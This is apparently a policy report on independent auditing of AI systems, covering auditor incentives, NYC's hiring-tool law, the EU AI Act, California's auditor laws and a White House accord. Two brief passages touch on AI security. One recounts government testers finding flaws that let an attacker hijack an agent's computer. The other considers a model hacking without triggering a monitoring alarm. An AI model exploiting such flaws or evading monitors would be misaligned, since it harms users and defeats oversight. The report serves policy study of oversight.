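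Under the old system, many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants assigned to them under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

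The plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This was modest compared with the differences between plants, but the largest polluters made most of the cuts, presumably because they had the most to fear from accurate reports.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, but repeat checks alone could be a strong deterrent. If an auditor falsifies three readings and each has a 20% chance of being remeasured, the chance that a technician remeasures at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

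### How far the result applies to AI

Bias audits of hiring tools are the closest match to Gujarat's audits, because many employers need them, several firms offer them, and someone else can recalculate the impact ratio from the same data. An official could assign auditors at random and have another firm repeat one audit in five.

Frontier AI has few developers and few qualified evaluators, and the evaluators have different skills. Assigning a specialist in deceptive models to a biology test would make the audit more independent but probably worse. A second team can rerun a test or reread transcripts, but two experts may honestly disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold such as CB-2.

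The pollution auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish plants, which gave plants a reason to improve. A developer in a voluntary AI audit can drop out if it dislikes the new rules. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt results, but weaker evidence that the same reforms would fix frontier AI audits.

### Ways to pay and supervise auditors

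Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. They don't recommend one because there is so little evidence about which works best. Even a 0.1% levy on a developer's revenue of $10 billion would raise $10 million, enough for between 16 and 33 audits at the lowest assurance level, by their cost estimates.

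Paying auditors from a pooled fund achieves little if each company still chooses its own auditor, because lenient auditors would still win more work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) therefore proposes a federal body that would collect fees from the industry and assign auditors. It would also accredit auditing firms, under government oversight.

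Accreditation means an outside body confirms an auditor's competence, for example by checking its staff's qualifications and reviewing its methods. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers of accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialties. This would help a bank that can't judge whether a firm knows how to test its hiring software. But an accredited firm can still be too lenient with its clients, and expensive requirements could drive out small specialists.

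To deal with that, Brundage and colleagues also want an overseer of auditors that could inspect their work and withdraw accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. The arrangements compare as follows:

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical commercial AI audit | The audited company | The audited company | Often nobody |
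| US audit of a public company's accounts | The audited company | The audited company | The oversight board |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Technicians who repeated some measurements |
| Proposed AI clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Fees from AI companies that opt in | The clearinghouse |

Oversight has not solved the problem in finance, where companies still choose and pay their auditors. The board's inspections have repeatedly found auditors following procedures so mechanically that they could miss larger problems. The clearinghouse would change how auditors are chosen, paid and overseen, but its fees would be voluntary. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out, unless customers, insurers or the law required it to take part.

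Some protections don't need a new institution. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that staff observe a waiting period before moving between AI companies and auditors. The White House accord, under which frontier developers promised to hire outside auditors, requires neither. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define independence or specify who is qualified to audit.

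### A small field that depends on its subjects

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees assessing the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its US counterpart had far less. These figures leave out the many people who audit hiring tools or ordinary computer security.

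Embedding staff with a developer uses a lot of this capacity. Apollo's six-person team at OpenAI would have been at least 30% of Apollo's January staff. A small evaluator that commits so many people to one developer may find it hard to leave a bad arrangement.

Recruitment is difficult because AI companies can pay more for the same skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because without one nobody can audit that role (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Miles Brundage suggests combining staff from accounting firms, security companies, nonprofits and universities. His institute, AVERI, had raised $7.5 million by January towards the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to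 Kahn. It promotes auditing and studies standards, but doesn't plan to sell audits.

Philanthropy and payments from AI companies provide most of the money for assessing frontier models. Companies are now offering far larger sums than the nonprofits have. For example, Anthropic's and Accenture's plans for embedded evaluation each average at least $200 million a year.

Evaluators that refuse developers' money may still need free access to the developers' models. If one run of a long task costs $50 in computing, a test with 2,000 runs costs $100,000, which is a lot for an organisation with 20 employees. OpenAI covers the computing costs in Transluce's pilot. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the riskiest models should give outside evaluators free access, according to Kahn. An evaluator with a right to free access has less reason to worry about losing it than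 one that receives it as a favour.

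## Government testing and legal duties to audit

Most audits of AI systems are voluntary. Few of the rules in force in December 2026 make them compulsory, and many let a company assess itself, decide whether the rule applies to it, or decline to take part. The best evidence on what happens when an outside audit is compulsory comes from New York City's law on hiring tools, which has applied since July 2023.

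### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use certain software to help decide whom to hire or promote. Every year, an independent auditor must compare how often the software favours people of each gender, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The employer must post the results on its website, including the impact ratios, and tell applicants that it uses the software. The city can fine the employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

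The law does not require software to meet any standard of fairness. An employer whose software selects women at half the rate of men complies if it publishes that figure, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. The law was meant to let applicants avoid employers with bad results, which would give employers a reason to use fairer software.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the city's rules also don't specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Auditors can even leave out certain periods of past data, as long as they disclose this.

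Employers have published few audits under the law. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students, acting as job seekers, searched for the required documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit under the law and found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

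### Why so few audits appeared

These counts don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because many may not have needed an audit. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a manager's.

Suppose two employers buy the same program for ranking résumés. One interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores. The other tells its managers to give the score no more weight than the covering letter. Only the first needs an audit, even if the second employer's managers almost always follow the score. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. As a result, an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt, a situation Wright and colleagues call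 "null compliance".

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits, because a low impact ratio could help rejected applicants or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case. A year-long violation would cost $547,500 at the top rate, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer might avoid having an audit, or have one and keep a bad result private. That could be why nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may instead have been fair, but the published reports aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

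The duty to publish also falls on the employer, although the software company usually holds the model and its training data. The city can regulate local employers much more easily than a software company based elsewhere. Because the city keeps no central collection of reports, the students had to search employers' websites one at a time. They may have missed some reports, and they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants.

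### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. In testimony to the City Council, DCWP said it had not received a significant number of complaints and would take an "education-first approach". But a lack of complaints is little evidence of compliance, because applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer used.

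In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had received two complaints in two years. Other people may have tried to complain and failed, because when state auditors made 12 test calls to the city about the law, staff directed only three correctly. DCWP had also checked 32 employers and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17.

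The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants themselves can do the least about these employers.

The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP has since gained more money, more staff and a division for research and data analysis. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects much more aggressive enforcement under DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. More investigators could catch employers that plainly rely on a score and publish nothing, but they can do little about employers that have arranged their hiring so that the law doesn't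 apply.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places the main duties on the company that develops a system, not on the employer or hospital that uses it. A system is high-risk if it is used for certain purposes, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or policing, or is a safety component of a regulated product. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security.

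For most of these systems, the developer carries out the assessment itself. Others need a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products:

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The developer, if it fully applies recognised European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
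| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Amendments in 2026 set these dates. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products, but the technical standards that developers need were not ready. Systems already on sale when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a company could sell an old hiring tool for years without an assessment.

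New York City requires an outsider to check one kind of statistic for a hiring tool. The EU doesn't require an outside check before the tool goes on sale, but it makes the company examine much more, including whether the tool is accurate enough for its purpose. The sepsis tool would get a stricter review, because European law usually requires a notified body to assess software that guides treatment.

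A developer that assesses itself still has to sign a declaration that the system complies and keep the evidence for ten years. National authorities can demand the evidence, order the developer to fix the system, or take it off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes it planned and documented in the first assessment. The FDA's change control plans work similarly.

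Developers also have some freedom to decide that the rules don't apply. A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts documents by type. However, the developer must write down its reasons and show them to the authorities on request, and systems that profile people can't be exempt. A program that ranks applicants by their predicted performance would therefore stay in the high-risk class even if managers gave its scores little weight. This closes the gap that the second employer in the New York example could use. New York's experience suggests that the authorities will need enough staff and money to check many developers' evidence.

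### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce any risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

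The Act doesn't require an outsider to carry out the evaluation. However, developers can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply, and those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models as well as testing the models themselves. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards.

The code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it fails to find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could apply often because so few evaluators are available. The second is when the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. This avoids repeating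 work, but small differences between successive models can add up.

Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. If the Commission has doubts, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and can order it to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers cover American developers selling in Europe as well as European ones, but no outsider has to approve a model before it goes on the market.

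### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit AI, neither of which requires anyone to have an audit.

Senate Bill 813 creates a status called "independent verification organisation" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply, what they have to show and when they can lose the status. The agency must consider their technical staff, methods and conflicts of interest. An organisation can take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on any changes to its funding that affect its independence.

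Under the enacted text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company does not have to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. An audit may still help a company that is sued over harm caused by its AI, because the law makes an audit that followed a recognised standard relevant to the case, though not conclusive.

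The legislature weakened the bill late in the process. A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) describes a version that would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards for AI systems, one for meeting the law and one for going well beyond it. The final law has no commission. It requires the agency to set criteria for auditors and hold working groups on standards, but not to write standards for the systems themselves. The state could therefore recognize an auditor without having set any standard for how safe a model should be.

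Assembly Bill 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. The agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the controls or processes a company needs to comply with state law. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of whether a developer follows its framework would probably count. A test of how well a model can write computer viruses might not count if no state law depends on the result.

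The law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to describe their methods and list any qualifications, but not to pass an exam. To keep auditors independent, it bars them from assessing their own work or negotiating for a job with the client during the audit. They also can't assign anyone to the audit who, as the client's employee in the previous 12 months, had an important role in the matter being audited. Accounting firms can follow their own profession's rules instead.

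Each report must state what the auditor examined, what it found, and which evidence or access was missing. These details would help a reader spot a narrow audit, but the auditor only has to give the report to the client, and the law does not require either of them to publish it. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a chance to fix the problem, and the agency can refer the case to the state's attorney general.

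The final law's revolving-door rule is also weaker than the original bill's. According to the committee's 2025 analysis, the original bill would have banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets auditors start looking for a job with the client the day after the audit ends.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing and California's rules might conflict with them. OpenAI supported the laws but would prefer national requirements. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she sees them as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. For now, the laws mainly affect companies that want an audit anyway. If California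 later makes audits compulsory, it will already have a list of auditors and a way to remove bad ones.

### Government institutes

Governments also test frontier models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) look for dangers such as models helping people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Both can draw on classified information that private evaluators rarely see.

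Neither US CAISI nor UK AISI can order a developer to hand over a model or delay its release. They work through voluntary agreements, and if they find a fault, the developer decides what to do about it. This can work well. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another weakness to take control of that computer and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

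OpenAI had strong reasons to fix those flaws, because they were easy to repair and would have harmed its own customers. A voluntary arrangement is less reliable when a finding would delay an important release. The developer can also decline to take part, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that provides for a voluntary federal review of up to 30 days for frontier models. That is longer than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra, and should be enough to run demanding tests and repeat the developer's own.

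Critics object that the government has not published the framework for these reviews. Some secrecy is sensible because it keeps the test questions away from criminals and out of training data. But the government could publish which dangers it tests for and what it does after a bad result without revealing the questions. Without that information, the public can't judge what it means when a developer says its model has been reviewed.

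### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

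1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

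The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are also to announce by then how they will introduce the technical controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

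The companies could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord doesn't define independence or specify who is qualified to audit. The published commitments don't cover what the auditors may see, whether they will publish their findings, or what a company must do if the findings are bad.

Even the auditor's task is unclear. In the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but the December statement refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety". These could be very different jobs. If a company's control is a program that scans its models' activity for signs of hacking, an accountant could confirm that the program ran every day and that staff answered every alarm. It would take a specialist with access to the model, and possibly months, to find out whether the model could hack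 without setting off the alarm. A company could choose the easier job and still say that it had kept its promise.

The companies may also write the missing standards. They have agreed to meet regularly to develop best practices. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the government's AI task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The companies know the technology best, but they would be deciding how strict their own audits should be.

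### Proposals for mandatory testing

Anthropic, one of the accord's signatories, wants a law that goes much further. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft. He argued that a qualified third party should have to test every model above a computing-power threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

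Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. Within six months of the law passing, each developer would have to engage at least one evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, could question the company, and would publish a review of the report. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what it liked, including criticism of how the company had treated it.

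Amodei extended these ideas in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His proposals differ from the accord in these ways:

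| | White House accord | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Six companies that volunteered | Developers of the largest models |
| What outsiders examine | Whether the company's controls work | How dangerous the models are, and the company's own account of the risks |
| What becomes public | Not specified | The evaluator's review |
| What follows from a bad result | The board committee makes sure that the company fixes the problem | The government can block or reverse a release, or stop risky training |

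The biggest difference is the government's power to block a release or training run. Under the accord, a company that disagreed with its auditor could release the model anyway. But a regulator with this power would need to know what test result justifies using it, and for many of the risks there is no agreed answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to is still notoriously difficult. A poor test could lead a regulator to block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

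David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. An established developer can pay for lawyers and evaluators and withstand a few months' delay more easily than a new competitor can, and it may help write the tests that the competitor has to pass.

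Anthropic would clearly have an interest in how such a law was written. But a threshold based on computing power would exempt most small companies, and a basic audit costs little compared with training a frontier model. The waiting period and the power to block training would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The risk of capture is greater in details such as who sets the threshold and who approves the evaluators. That risk is at least as great under the accord, which lets the companies choose their own auditors and may let them write the standards too.
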